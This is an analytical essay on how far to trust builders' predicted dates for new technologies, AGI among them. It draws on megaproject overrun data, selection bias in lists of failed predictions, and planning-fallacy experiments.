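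People closer to the technology had a mixed record. In 2011 the US Department of Energy, which was funding the research, aimed to cut the cost of electricity from large solar plants to about six cents per kilowatt-hour by 2020, and in 2017 it announced that the industry had met the goal. But a federal programme that began in 1975 had aimed for panels at 50 cents a watt by 1985. Allowing for inflation, manufacturers reached that price around 2010, after roughly three times as long as planned. Both targets were goals rather than forecasts, so the comparison is only rough.

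### Four features, tested on late projects

The punctual projects have some obvious things in common, but late projects may have them too.

| Case | Science settled | Builder controlled the milestone | Money grew | Several routes at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moon landing | Mostly | Yes | Yes | For some parts |
| Genome | Yes | Yes | No, it came in under budget | Yes, with a rival |
| Covid vaccines | Partly | No, regulators decided | Yes | Yes |
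| Chips | Mostly | Shared with suppliers | Yes | Yes |
| Atomic bomb | By December 1942 | Yes | Yes, about fivefold | Yes |
| Boeing 747 | Yes | Mostly | Yes | No |

The science behind the Moon landing and the genome project was already settled. According to Logsdon's *Planning for a Lunar Journey*, by 1961 NASA could tell Kennedy that a landing was technologically feasible by 1967 if he funded it. The genome project could have used the methods available in 1990, but they would have been far too slow and expensive. Moderna was less certain, and warned investors that regulators had never approved a product using its messenger RNA technology.

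Unlike these projects, the James Webb Space Telescope was late. In 1998 NASA planned to launch it in 2007, but it launched in December 2021, a stretch factor of about 2.5. Astronomers already understood how telescopes work, but hard engineering can delay a project even when the science is settled.

*Control of the milestone.* Boeing had about as much control over the 787 as it had over the 747. When it launched the 787 in April 2004, it planned to deliver the first one in May 2008. It did so in September 2011, taking 1.8 times as long as planned. Boeing had suppliers design large sections of the 787, so it arguably had less control than before. But the managers of the National Ignition Facility ran their own laser and were still ten years late. Control seems to help most when the builder can drop work that the milestone doesn't require, as Mueller did with his test flights.

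*Growing money* is the weakest of the four, because extra money is often a sign that a project is in trouble. Apollo cost nearly $20 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, and the Manhattan Project's budget rose from $400 million in the December 1942 plan to about $2 billion. But ITER's budget roughly quadrupled and the Webb telescope's rose about tenfold, and both were still years late.

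Some of the projects that met their dates pursued several routes at once. The Manhattan Project separated uranium in three ways while also making plutonium. When its first design for a plutonium bomb failed in 1944, it switched to one that a small team was already studying. Pfizer and BioNTech tested several vaccine candidates and kept the best.

An HIV vaccine is the test case here. In May 1997 President Clinton, deliberately echoing Kennedy, called for one within ten years. Researchers tried several approaches and government funding rose several-fold, but there is still no vaccine, so the stretch factor (actual time divided by predicted time) is above 2.9. Most people who caught Covid recovered, which showed that the immune system could beat the virus, whereas almost nobody clears HIV without treatment.

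Having several routes to a technology also helps a builder less when it owns only one of them. Britain backed a range of vaccines and got one on time, but that didn't make AstraZeneca more likely to meet its date. Similarly, the variety among the 56 fusion companies makes it more likely that at least one will succeed by the 2030s, but it doesn't make any one company's date more reliable.

None of the four features guarantees that a project will be on time, and each is missing or incomplete in at least one project that kept its date. The best single clue is whether somebody has already made the central step work, even at a small scale, which is a narrower test than "settled science". The accurate estimate was made after the chain reaction, while MAUD's was made before it. Commonwealth's magnet fits less well, since it arrived nearly on time without such a demonstration. With four features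 and so few cases, almost any rule can be made to fit, so this one deserves only modest confidence.

### What is left of the first premise

These cases are consistent with the premise that builders' dates are usually too early, because cases picked for their success can't show how common success is. They do show that a reader shouldn't apply the same correction to every date. Doubling the time in Webb's "excellent" forecast, a mild correction by the standards of self-driving cars, would have put the Moon landing in 1977.

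Builders are more likely to miss the date they are working towards than their outer date, the one they would be surprised to miss. NASA missed its target by about a year and a half but still met its outer date. Someone who hears a single date from a builder should ask which kind it is and how likely the builder thinks it is to be met.

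## How the choice of cases can distort the record

The punctual projects described so far were chosen because they were punctual, and most of the late ones because people still talk about them, so the cases are not a random sample. A reader needs to know in which direction each group biases the record before using it to correct anyone's predicted date.

| Cases | Why they got in | Effect on how builders look |
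|---|---|---|
| Musk's 37 self-driving claims | One man's claims, hits included | Fair to Musk, but he is one person |
| Seven claims by his rivals | Famous, partly for failing | Too harsh |
| Seven fusion claims | Best-known projects | Probably too harsh |
| AI's founders | Quotations that people still repeat | Too harsh |
| Eight punctual projects | They roughly met their dates | Too kind |

Mixing the last group with the others doesn't make a fair sample, because the result depends on how many cases from each group somebody happened to include.

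Choosing cases by their outcome also makes it harder to identify causes. In *How the cases you choose affect the answers you get*, Geddes (1990) retested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases chosen without regard to outcome, and all three conclusions changed. The features that punctual projects seem to share haven't been tested this way.

### Failures are easier to find

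In October 2019 Musk said that production of Tesla's Model Y would begin by summer 2020. It began in January 2020. Few people mention this prediction, while his prediction of a million robotaxis appears in almost every article about missed predictions. Once a product is on sale, people stop seeing its launch date as a prediction, so anyone searching for old predictions will tend to miss it.

Hudson Labs (2026) tried to avoid this distortion by listing 151 of Musk's predictions about Tesla on every subject, from factories to insurance. Of the 47 he made up to January 2022, 44 have a clear result, and eight of those (18%) came true on time, compared with 8% of his self-driving claims. Some of the misses were tiny. For example, he said Tesla would comfortably exceed 500,000 deliveries in 2020, and it delivered 499,550. Including the forgotten claims roughly doubles his success rate, but he still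 missed about four times in five.

Other lists leave out successes by design. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) collects 44 claims by 30 people. The chess player David Levy won his bet that no computer would beat him by 1978, but the list includes only later extensions of the bet, which he lost.

AGIRecord, an anonymous archive of 37 AI predictions, has a similar rule. Its *Methodology &amp; scope* says that a prediction whose date has passed qualifies if the speaker "has been publicly falsified or has retracted". This rule does little to distort the AGI entries, because by most definitions nobody has built AGI, so no predicted date could have been met. But counting only the dates that have passed also distorts the record. Suppose AGI arrives in 2040 and forecasters' guesses are spread evenly around that year. In 2026, only the earliest guesses have come due,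 and all of them are wrong. A list of results so far would show a success rate of zero, even though the group was right on average.

The choice of cases can also make forecasters look better than they are. The annual State of AI Report (2026) has graded all 69 forecasts it made from 2018 to 2025, counting 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. *The Calls We Got Right*, on the same website, presents eleven of the best. The page gives the full totals, but a visitor who read only the list might think the forecasters were almost never wrong.

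In an invented example, 100 companies each announce one date, and 40 of them meet it. Years later, a journalist compiling a list finds 60% of the missed dates, because people complained about them, but only 10% of the dates that companies met. Her list therefore has 36 missed dates and 4 met ones, a miss rate of 90%, when the true rate was 60%.

| | Really happened | On the journalist's list |
|---|---|---|
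| On time | 40 | 4 |
| Late | 60 | 36 |
| On-time rate | 40% | 10% |

Every entry on her list is accurate, and the list is still badly misleading. In general,

apparent on-time rate = p ÷ (p + k(1 − p))

where p is the true rate and k is how many times likelier a missed date is to reach the list than a met one. Here p is 0.4 and k is 6.

None of the seven claims by Musk's rivals came true on time. If the true success rate were 40%, a fair sample of seven would contain no successes about 3% of the time, but a sample as skewed as the journalist's would contain none about 48% of the time. Nobody has measured k for self-driving cars, so we can't rule out from these seven claims that rival builders were right fairly often.

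The check is to ask of any list whether a claim that came true could have got onto it.

### Companies that closed

Leaving out companies that closed distorts the record the other way, making builders look more punctual than they were. A company that shuts down stops giving dates and interviews, so a scorer who starts from today's companies will miss it. Suppose ten start-ups each promise a product by a certain date. Three deliver on time, two deliver late and five go bankrupt without delivering. A scorer who looks only at the survivors finds that 60% delivered on time, when the real figure is 30%.

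Someone listing robotaxi companies in late 2026 would probably start with Waymo and Tesla and could easily forget Argo AI, which has shut down. The fusion industry's annual survey likewise leaves out companies that failed after 2021, since they no longer answer it in 2026.

Researchers can correct for this distortion by starting from an old list of companies and following all of them forward. If a company closed without delivering, its claim should stay in the record and rank as later than every finished claim. The median is then the figure to use, as with open claims.

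Early failures can disappear from the record even more completely. People still quote Wilbur Wright's gloomy prediction about flight because he later flew. French enthusiasts founded a society to promote heavier-than-air flying machines in 1863, forty years before the Wrights took off. Its members presumably had hopes about dates too, but hardly anyone looks them up.

### Choosing the milestone afterwards

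A scorer who already knows the outcome can make the same forecast look good or bad. In *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, the blogger Al Fin (2009) reported that Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, expected human-level AI around 2025 to 2028. Legg was 90% confident that it would come between 2018 and 2036. AGIRecord's *Shane Legg* lists a similar forecast from 2011 as a prediction for 2018 and marks it wrong because human-level AI did not arrive that year.

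If Legg split the remaining 10% equally between the two ends, he thought there was about a one in twenty chance of human-level AI before 2018. The archive counts his forecast as wrong because this didn't happen, though he considered it very unlikely. Under this rule, a forecaster who gives an honest range does worse than one who gives a single date, because the forecast fails as soon as the early end of the range passes. A fairer score would reflect that 2025, the year he thought most likely, has passed and that his range has ten years left.

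The scoring rules guard against hindsight by fixing the milestone before anyone checks the outcome. This rule is easier to follow if one person writes down the milestone and another looks up what happened. State of AI Report publishes its forecasts with deadlines and never edits the wording, but it grades them itself.

### Forty claims from one person

Musk made 37 of the 44 self-driving claims in the record. Even forty claims from one optimistic person are mostly evidence of his optimism, rather than of how builders in general predict.

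Medical researchers have the same difficulty when they survey many patients from a few clinics, because patients at one clinic tend to resemble each other. The usual correction, from *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*, is

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

effective number of claims = number of claims ÷ design effect

Here m is the number of claims each speaker made. The correlation ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that comes from differences between speakers. It is 0 when one speaker's claims turn out no more alike than claims by different speakers, and 1 when all of a speaker's claims turn out the same way.

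For forty claims by one person, the correction gives:

| Assumed ρ | Design effect | Worth this many independent claims |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 |
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 32.2 | 1.2 |

These values of ρ are assumptions. Measuring ρ requires comparing several speakers who each made several claims, so one speaker's claims aren't enough. Most measured values fall between 0 and 0.2, but they usually describe groups of different people, such as students in a class. Forty claims by the same man about the same software should be much more alike, so 0.5 seems reasonable.

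If the outcomes of one person's claims have a correlation of 0.5, forty claims from that person give about as much information about builders in general as two claims from different people. Suppose 40% of the forty claims came true on time. If forty different builders made them, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 25% to 55%. If one builder made them all, the margin of error is nearly 70 percentage points in each direction, so the true rate for builders in general could be almost anything.

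Even if the correlation between Musk's 37 claims is only 0.2, they amount to fewer than five independent ones. His rivals' seven claims are better evidence about the industry than his 37, provided the rivals weren't just copying each other, though they probably were a little.

Someone who only wants to know how much to trust Musk can use far more of his record, but repeated claims still shouldn't count as separate evidence. In 2019 and early 2020 he gave three successive dates for Tesla's Battery Day, which took place in September 2020, after all three. Hudson Labs counts this one delayed event as three misses.

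A simple fix is to average each speaker's claims first and then average across speakers. This can change the answer considerably. Keenable's list has 44 misses, but a companion list that allows only one per person has 23. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* compared real progress with the group's own scenario of very fast AI development. When every prediction was counted separately, AI had moved at an average of 75% of the scenario's speed. Grouping related predictions first lowered that to between 58% and 66%. The forecasters thought the grouped figure was the better measure, and by that measure the separate count had made them look more accurate than they were.

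### Optimists become founders

People who expect AGI in 2030 are more likely to start a company to build it than people who expect it in 2090, so the heads of AI companies could be unusually optimistic even before they have a financial reason to predict short timelines.

Imagine 1,000 equally well-informed people whose guesses for AGI average 2045, with about two-thirds of them within ten years of that. Only those who expect it before 2035 think a company is worth starting. About 160 people qualify, and their average guess is 2030. They are fifteen years more optimistic than the whole group, although none of them knows more than anyone else and nobody is lying. (These numbers are invented.)

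AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, looked for this selection effect in a database of public predictions. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI about two decades earlier than the median AI researcher outside AGI. Optimists may be more likely to go into AGI research, but AGI researchers may also have known something the others didn't, and AI Impacts accepts that it can't easily separate the two explanations. Futurists, who don't build anything, were slightly more optimistic than the AGI researchers. This is weak evidence that optimism doesn't require inside knowledge, because the samples are small. All the data predates ChatGPT.

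Small businesses provide better evidence, because researchers can follow people from before they start one. Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2014), in *Entrepreneurship*, used a British survey that began in 1991 with about 12,000 people. In yearly interviews, interviewers asked them whether they expected to be better off financially in a year's time, and a year later asked whether they were better off.

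Employees who later became self-employed were already too optimistic about their finances, more so than employees who never did. The two groups' finances turned out much the same, so the difference was in their expectations. Those who became self-employed grew even more optimistic once they worked for themselves, and Dawson and colleagues concluded that optimists choose self-employment, which then makes them more optimistic.

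In a later paper, Dawson, de Meza and colleagues (2018) found that among people who became business owners, those who had been more optimistic than average as employees earned about 30% less than those who had been less optimistic. If the optimists had simply been better at spotting opportunities, they should have earned more.

A British plumber's hopes for next year's income are very different from an executive's date for AGI, so the 30% can't be applied directly here. But Legg's belief came before his job. He had been forecasting human-level AI since 1999, and he was publishing a yearly review of his AI predictions before he co-founded DeepMind in 2010 (Legg, 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*).

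This weakens the value of agreement among AI executives. If five of them give similar dates and their errors have a correlation of 0.5 (again assumed), they count as only about 1.7 independent opinions. The bias remains even if the executives are sincere. Asking well-informed people who had no reason to join the industry helps more, but they are biased too, because people who find AGI implausible are more likely to stay out.

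### A fairer list

Most of these problems come from collecting claims after the results are known. A fair *sampling frame* is a complete list of the people or companies that could be included, fixed before anyone knows the outcomes. To build one for self-driving cars, a researcher could:

1. Take every company that held a California permit to test self-driving cars in January 2018.
2. Keep all of them, including those that later closed.
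3. Record the first date each company gave after that month for its main service, or "no date" if it never gave one.
4. Score those claims without adding any others.

If the record listed every company once, with "no date" for those that announced none, companies that made many public predictions would count the same as those that made few or none. The "no date" entries are useful because, if only the most optimistic companies announce dates, their record is a poor guide to what the others believed.

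The same method could work for fusion, starting with the companies that answered the 2021 industry survey. The survey's main question was about when the first plant will run, whoever builds it, so the researcher would also need each company's date for its own plant. Most of those dates are in the 2030s, but the dates for intermediate steps, such as finishing a prototype, are already falling due.

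Several published databases do part of the job:

- Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They invited people because they had published at leading AI venues, which has nothing to do with fame or with being wrong, and they checked whether those who replied differed from those who didn't. But few of these researchers run companies, and many of their dates are decades away.
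- State of AI Report keeps every forecast it makes, with a deadline of about a year. Its rate of full hits is 48%. Those are the forecasts of one team of commentators, though, so they have the same weakness as Musk's 37.
- AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* collects public predictions of human-level AI whether or not they have failed. Predictions made before and after 2000 put it about equally far away. It includes only people who chose to speak publicly.

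None of the three is a complete set of dates builders gave for their own products. Compiling one would take a few weeks in newspaper archives. The California list would be a good place to begin, since most dates companies gave in 2018 have now passed.

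## How late large projects and research programmes usually run

Researchers and auditors have kept much larger records for railways, office buildings, software and weapons than anyone has for new technologies. In most of these fields the typical project finished on time or ran up to a fifth over schedule, and a minority finished extremely late. The self-driving and fusion companies did much worse than the typical project in these fields.

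### Reference class forecasting

*Reference class forecasting* turns the outside view into a procedure that a planning office can follow. It has four steps:

1. Choose a class of finished projects that resemble the new one.
2. Find out how far each of them overran its original estimate, which gives a range of outcomes instead of one number.
3. Decide where in that range the new project belongs. The default is the middle, and a planner should move away from it only for a reason that separated early projects from late ones in the past.
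4. Lengthen the new estimate by the overrun at that point.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish economic geographer, brought the method into British government in 2004 with *Procedures for dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning*. Planners who use the Department for Transport's *TAG Unit A1.2 Scheme Costs* must now base their adjustment for optimism on an outside view. The current figures for that adjustment come from Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the Evidence Behind the Optimism Bias Uplifts for Transport Appraisals* (2020), which takes much of its data from Flyvbjerg's own database.

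The consultants define an overrun as

schedule overrun = (actual time ÷ planned time) − 1

so the stretch factor is simply 1 plus the overrun. They start the clock when the government approves the full business case and stop it when the project opens.

Suppose a city approves a tram line in December 2026 and plans to open it five years later, in December 2031. Trams belong to the rail class, which has schedule data for 133 projects. Half of those overran by 20% or less, so the middle forecast is six years, with the line opening in December 2032. Four-fifths overran by 61% or less, so a city that would be badly hurt by a late opening should plan for just over eight years, until the start of 2035. Even then, there is a one in five chance that the line will open later.

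Using only British rail projects would give the city a median overrun of 9%, but there are only eight of them, and Oxford Global Projects considers fewer than 20 too few. A narrower class is more similar to the new project but shows the bad outcomes less reliably.

### How late projects run, by type

| Type | Projects with schedule data | Share that ran late | Median stretch factor | One in five exceeded | Median cost overrun |
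|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rail | 133 | 6 in 10 | 1.20 | 1.61 | 19% |
| Roads | 340 | 7 in 10 | 1.11 | 1.57 | 16% |
| Bridges and tunnels | 54 | 6 in 10 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 20% |
| Buildings | 112 | 6 in 10 | 1.05 | 1.68 | 13% |
| IT systems | 1,318 | 5 in 10 | 1.00 | 1.58 | 0% |
| IT systems, UK only | 36 | 8 in 10 | 1.51 | 2.40 | 0% |

The median IT project finished on time, but one in five took more than 1.58 times as long as planned. British IT projects did far worse, and there are enough of them to meet the consultants' minimum sample size. Someone forecasting when a British software system will be finished could therefore justify multiplying the planned duration by 1.0, the median for all IT projects, or by 1.5, the median for British ones, and the procedure doesn't determine which is right.

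The averages leave out the worst cases because the consultants drop the top and bottom 5% before calculating them. The mean cost overrun for IT projects is then 42%. Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner keep the extreme cases in their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*, which uses a later version of the database, and get 73%. About 18% of IT projects went over budget by at least half, and those projects overran by 447% on average.

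Cost figures can't stand in for schedule figures, although people often quote them that way. For these five project types, researchers have cost data on about 6,900 projects and schedule data on fewer than 2,000. Cost overruns can also be larger or smaller than schedule overruns. Bridges and tunnels typically cost a fifth more than planned but opened almost on time, while British IT systems typically kept to budget but took 50% longer than planned. Gas-processing plants overrun their schedules by nearly 30% on average and their budgets by about 11%, according to *Gas Plant Cost, Schedule Targeting Trails Industry Average*, by the consultancy IPA.

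AI executives usually give their dates long before anyone approves a detailed plan, so it would help to know how much worse early estimates are. Oxford Global Projects gives figures for two earlier stages of approval. At those stages the medians are the same, and only the bad outcomes are worse. The consultants conclude that planning mostly removes extreme cases.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. For rail, roads, bridges and buildings, the level that one project in five exceeded rises by exactly 12 percentage points at the earliest stage and 17 at the middle stage. Four separate sets of projects would be unlikely to match exactly, so the consultants probably estimated one adjustment and added it to every type.

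### "Over budget, over time"

The most quoted statistics on late projects come from Flyvbjerg's database. It covers more than 16,000 projects in 136 countries, going back to 1910, according to *Why do large projects go over budget?* in strategy+business. Flyvbjerg and Gardner report in a summary for the Next Big Idea Club that nearly 48% finished on budget, 8.5% finished on budget and on time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits.

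People often quote the middle number as "91.5% of projects go over budget, over schedule, or both", which would include any that overspent but finished on time. The share that were late could be anywhere from 39% to 91.5%. At least 39% were late, because 48% kept to budget but only 8.5% also kept to time. The share would be 39% if every project that overspent finished on time, and 91.5% if they were all late. The table above suggests somewhere in the middle for ordinary infrastructure.

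Flyvbjerg's older "iron law of megaprojects", described in an article for the Cato Institute, is more pessimistic. It holds that about one in ten megaprojects is on budget, one in ten is on schedule and one in ten delivers its benefits, so about one in a thousand succeeds at all three. That multiplication assumes the three outcomes are unrelated, but a well-run project is more likely to achieve all three. In the later database, which covers a wider range of projects, the figure is one in 200.

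### What American auditors find

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, publishes a yearly review of NASA's major projects. The latest, GAO's *NASA* (2026), covers 18 projects in development. Twelve were on schedule, one was early and five were late, so the median delay was zero. The late projects were behind by between seven months and just over four years.

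Most of those dates are still untested, though, because only four of the 18 projects had finished. A space probe launched three months early, and the other three projects were between 2.8 and 3.8 years late. NASA approved the Orion crew capsule in 2015 for a flight by April 2023, but it carried astronauts around the Moon in April 2026, taking 1.4 times as long as planned. An experimental quiet supersonic plane took 2.2 times as long as planned. Four projects are too few to establish a rate, but they show that a median of zero can hide long delays.

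NASA also commits to a launch date unusually late in a project, only after it has finished developing the technology and completed a preliminary design. Even so, three of the four projects that finished missed their dates by years.

GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that major weapons programmes take an average of just over 12 years to deliver a first usable version. That is the total time from the start of a programme, not the delay. The 43 programmes that had delivered took 11 years on average, and 17 others expected to take 12.4. The average leaves out six programmes that had no new delivery date, most of them because they were so late that they were redoing their schedules.

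Three more programmes had ended or were about to end. The oldest was the ground control system for GPS satellites, which had taken over 13 years and $7 billion when an Air Force official recommended cancelling it. Another eight kept their delivery dates but postponed the tests or production decisions that come before delivery, and GAO expects more delays. An unchanged delivery date isn't good evidence that a programme is on time if the earlier steps have slipped.

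### Nuclear reactors and first-of-a-kind plants

Nuclear reactors have some of the worst records of any large project. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's book gives an average cost overrun of 120%, and more than half of the reactors overran by at least 50%. Schedules for four recent reactors, all the first of their design in their countries, look like this:

| Reactor | Work began or licence granted | Planned | Reached | Stretch factor |
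|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barakah 1, United Arab Emirates | July 2012 | 2017 | April 2021 | 1.6 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | February 2012 | 2016 | July 2023 | 2.3 |
| Flamanville 3, France | December 2007 | 2012 | December 2024 | 3.4 |
| Olkiluoto 3, Finland | August 2005 | 2009 | April 2023 | 4.0 |

These projects are famous partly because they were late, so typical projects are probably less late. China and South Korea, which have built the same designs repeatedly, have finished many reactors much closer to schedule.

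For the RAND Corporation's *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants* (1981), Merrow, Phillips and Myers collected confidential data from 34 companies on 44 North American plants that made chemicals, fuels or metals, most of them first-of-a-kind. They found that most of the error in cost estimates came from three things: how far the technology departed from earlier plants, how well the builder had defined the project and its site, and how complicated the plant was. Builders tended to blame inflation, new regulations, strikes and bad weather, but these accounted for less of the error. Companies could have known about all three main causes before they spent serious money.

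The study measured cost and output rather than lateness, so it gives no figure for how much longer the plants took than planned. But more than half of them were still missing their production goals in the second six months after they started up. Someone who judged the plants by their opening dates would have counted many as finished when they didn't yet do what their builders had promised.

RAND also recorded how long each stage took. Research and development averaged 25 months and construction 24, but research ranged from 0 to 170 months and construction from 4 to 53. (Some of the zeros are standard plants that needed no research.) The averages alone don't show that research time was less predictable than construction time.

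### The argument over baselines

In 2002 Flyvbjerg and two colleagues compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects and found an average overrun of 28%. They argued that honest error couldn't explain the overruns and that the best explanation was deliberate underestimation, or strategic misrepresentation. In 2018 Flyvbjerg's best-known critics, the construction management researchers Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, published a reply that called such claims "fake news".

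The critics object mainly to the baseline. Flyvbjerg compares the final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build, when engineers may have barely begun the design. The project then changes, as when a city adds a station or moves a tunnel, so the estimate and the final cost are for different projects. Overruns are much smaller when measured from the signing of the construction contract. Love and his colleagues found an average of about 12% in 276 Australian projects. The critics also object that nobody can infer motives from a list of overruns, and that outsiders can't check the data because Flyvbjerg hasn't published it all.

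Flyvbjerg and his co-authors replied that the decision to build is the right baseline because that is when somebody relies on the estimate. By the time a contractor signs, much of the increase has already happened. They also argued that changes of scope are common enough for a competent planner to expect them.

The size of the James Webb Space Telescope's cost overrun depends heavily on which estimate it is compared with. Flyvbjerg's database lists the telescope as 450% over budget, or five and a half times the estimate, but it cost about ten times what NASA expected in the 1990s.

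Flyvbjerg has the stronger argument for someone deciding how to act on an announced date, because a ministry that plans around an executive's statement relies on it as first made, however much the product changes later. But the critics are right that overruns alone can't show motives.

A smaller problem is that when Flyvbjerg's followers measure cost overruns, they leave out the reserve that planners set aside for surprises, so a 20% overrun doesn't mean that the budget was 20% short. When the Department for Transport looked at British rail estimates with the reserves and existing adjustments included, costs rose by only 7% on average. Similarly, a date that a builder has already padded shouldn't get the full correction.

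Oxford Global Projects, which sells reference class forecasting, reviewed the research and found that the method generally improves forecasts. In a comparison on 56 construction projects, it beat two standard techniques, and it did best when the reference class came from the same company. The review also reports results that went against the method. A study of 65 chemical projects found it usable only for large projects of a uniform type, and a study in Saudi Arabia got better results by modelling the causes of overruns. The reviewers recommend combining the outside view with a detailed inside one.

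### Which classes resemble AI

A data centre is mostly a building, and buildings have a median stretch factor of 1.05, with one in five above 1.68. Data centres may do better because they consist of similar halls built over and over. Solar farms, which also repeat one simple unit, are among the project types with the smallest cost overruns in Flyvbjerg and Gardner's figures.

The power supply will probably cause more delay than the building. The data have no separate category for gas-fired stations, but the 30% average overrun for gas-processing plants suggests that one would take about 1.3 times as long as planned, and a new reactor could take two to four times as long. The data centre can't run until both the building and the power are ready. If each had a 40% chance of being on time, about the rate for buildings, and the delays were unrelated, the chance of both being on time would be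 only 16%. An executive's date for a finished campus therefore needs a larger correction than a date for the building alone.

Training the next version of an existing AI model is most like an IT project. The company knows the method, has done it before and controls the release. A factor of 1.0 is a reasonable starting point, with a one in five chance that it exceeds about 1.6. Large government software systems, which make up much of the British IT record, are probably a worse match, since they have to serve many departments and replace old systems that people still depend on.

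AGI doesn't fit any of these classes well. Every project in the table began with an approved plan for something engineers already knew how to build. The closest cases to AGI are the weapons programmes that started before their technology was ready. Since 2018, 18 of 40 programmes on a fast track meant to take no more than five years have begun with immature technology. GAO followed nine that had several immature technologies and found limited progress in maturing them.

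The table's factors of 1.0 to 1.2 suit projects like roads, but AGI is an unsolved research problem. Self-driving cars and fusion are better guides because their builders also gave dates before they had a working method, although there are fewer of those claims and they aren't a fair sample. RAND found that estimates were least accurate where the technology was newest. None of these records contains enough projects like AGI to produce a factor for it.

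## Whether the planning fallacy applies to forecasts for a whole field

A city planning a tram line predicts when it will finish its own work, but Hassabis's AGI date is a forecast for the whole field. A correction based on late projects applies to his date only if people also underestimate how long other people's work will take.

### What the experiments found

Kahneman and Tversky blamed the planning fallacy on the inside view. For example, most people predicting when a new kitchen will be ready picture it being installed step by step. Each possible mishap is unlikely, so they tend to leave them all out.

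Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, tested this idea in five studies of students. First they phoned 37 psychology students close to finishing their theses and asked when they expected to submit. They also asked for two other dates, one if everything went as well as it possibly could and one if everything went as badly as it could.

| Question | Average prediction | Finished by their own date |
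|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 days | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 days | 29.7% |
| Everything goes badly | 48.6 days | 48.7% |

The students took 55.5 days on average, 1.6 times as long as they had predicted. That average leaves out four who still hadn't finished two semesters later, so the true average is higher. Fewer than half finished by even their worst-case date.

To test whether the students had only wanted to look efficient, the psychologists asked 104 others to predict when they would finish a piece of coursework and a chore, such as fixing a bicycle. The psychologists told only some of these students that they would check the predictions against the results. Both groups were equally optimistic, and took about 1.8 times as long as they had predicted. They felt 74% sure of their coursework dates and met 37% of them. The students had nothing to sell, so this is good evidence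 that people can predict dates that are too early even when they aren't promoting anything.

In the third study, students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task. About 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task, 7% were about past experience and 3% were about what might go wrong. When they explained why they had finished earlier tasks late, they tended to blame one-off events outside their control.

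Reminding students of their past lateness barely helped. Their bias towards early dates disappeared only when they also had to work out how that experience might apply to the new assignment. Even then, individual predictions were no more accurate, because they were now as likely to be too late as too early. Correcting an executive's date might likewise remove the bias towards early dates and still leave a large error.

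The last study is the most relevant to field-wide forecasts. Buehler and colleagues asked 123 new students to predict when somebody else would finish an assignment. The people doing the work expected to take 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers guessed 8.5, so they overestimated the time by slightly more than the workers underestimated it. Observers who had read only the worker's plans guessed 8.0 days, while those who had seen only the worker's past record guessed 8.8, a difference small enough that it could be chance. If the difference is real, an investor who listens to a founder's roadmap may likewise expect an earlier finish.

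Researchers have found the bias many times since. *Backward planning*, which tests whether people predict better when they plan backwards from the goal, cites studies showing it in personal, academic and work tasks. The size of the bias is much less consistent. In the 1994 studies alone, the stretch factor ranged from 1.2 to 1.8, so these experiments don't provide a reliable number to apply to AGI.

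### Misremembered time

Psychologists also disagree about the cause of the planning fallacy. Roy and Christenfeld (2007), in *Bias in memory predicts bias in estimation of future task duration*, argue that people do use their past experience but remember tasks as shorter than they were. Someone who remembers a four-hour drive as taking three will allow three hours for the next one. In their two experiments, people underestimated past and future durations in similar ways, but they did not underestimate how long a task would take when it was new to them.

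If people underestimate how long a task will take because they misremember how long past tasks took, accurate records should correct the error. Roy, Mitten and Christenfeld (2008), in *Correcting Memory Improves Accuracy of Predicted Task Duration*, told people how long tasks had actually taken, and their predictions improved in all three experiments. In one experiment the durations were other people's averages, a small-scale version of the outside view.

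The two explanations have different implications for AGI. If people make the error because they concentrate on their plans, it should be especially likely on a project nobody has tried before, because there is no record to check the plan against. If they make it because they misremember, it should be weaker for AGI, since nobody has past experience of building it to misremember. The self-driving and fusion companies were also attempting something new, and their dates were still years too early. That counts somewhat against the memory explanation, although the companies could also have given early dates to promote their work.

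The experiments can't settle whether the planning fallacy applies to forecasts for a technology, because their tasks took minutes, while a reactor takes decades. Roy and Christenfeld (2008), in *Effect of task length on remembered and predicted duration*, used tasks lasting between one and fifteen minutes and found that people overestimated the duration of those under two minutes.

### Ten late teams and an early winner

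Even if every company in a field suffers from the planning fallacy, a forecast for the whole field can still be about right, because the field reaches a milestone as soon as one company does.

Imagine ten companies that each promise an electric airliner in five years. Each one has these chances (the numbers are invented):

| Years it takes | Chance |
|---|---|
| 5 | 10% |
| 8 | 20% |
| 10 | 40% |
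| 15 | 30% |

A company takes 10.6 years on average, a stretch factor of 2.1, and nine times out of ten it is late. But if the companies' delays are unrelated,

chance that at least one is on time = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%

On average the first airliner arrives after 6.1 years, only about a year later than all ten companies promised. The more companies there are, the earlier the first one tends to finish:

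| Companies | Chance that one is on time | Average wait for the first airliner | Stretch factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.6 years | 2.1 |
| 3 | 27% | 8.0 years | 1.6 |
| 10 | 65% | 6.1 years | 1.2 |
| 30 | 96% | 5.1 years | 1.0 |

Suppose companies promise electric airliners in five years but usually take twice as long. An airport that planned for ten years would be making a sensible correction for any one company, but on average it would be ready about four years after the first electric airliner arrived.

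The advantage of having many companies depends heavily on their delays being unrelated. If ten companies building electric airliners are all waiting for a lighter battery that nobody has invented, they will all be late together, and having ten of them won't make the first airliner arrive any sooner.

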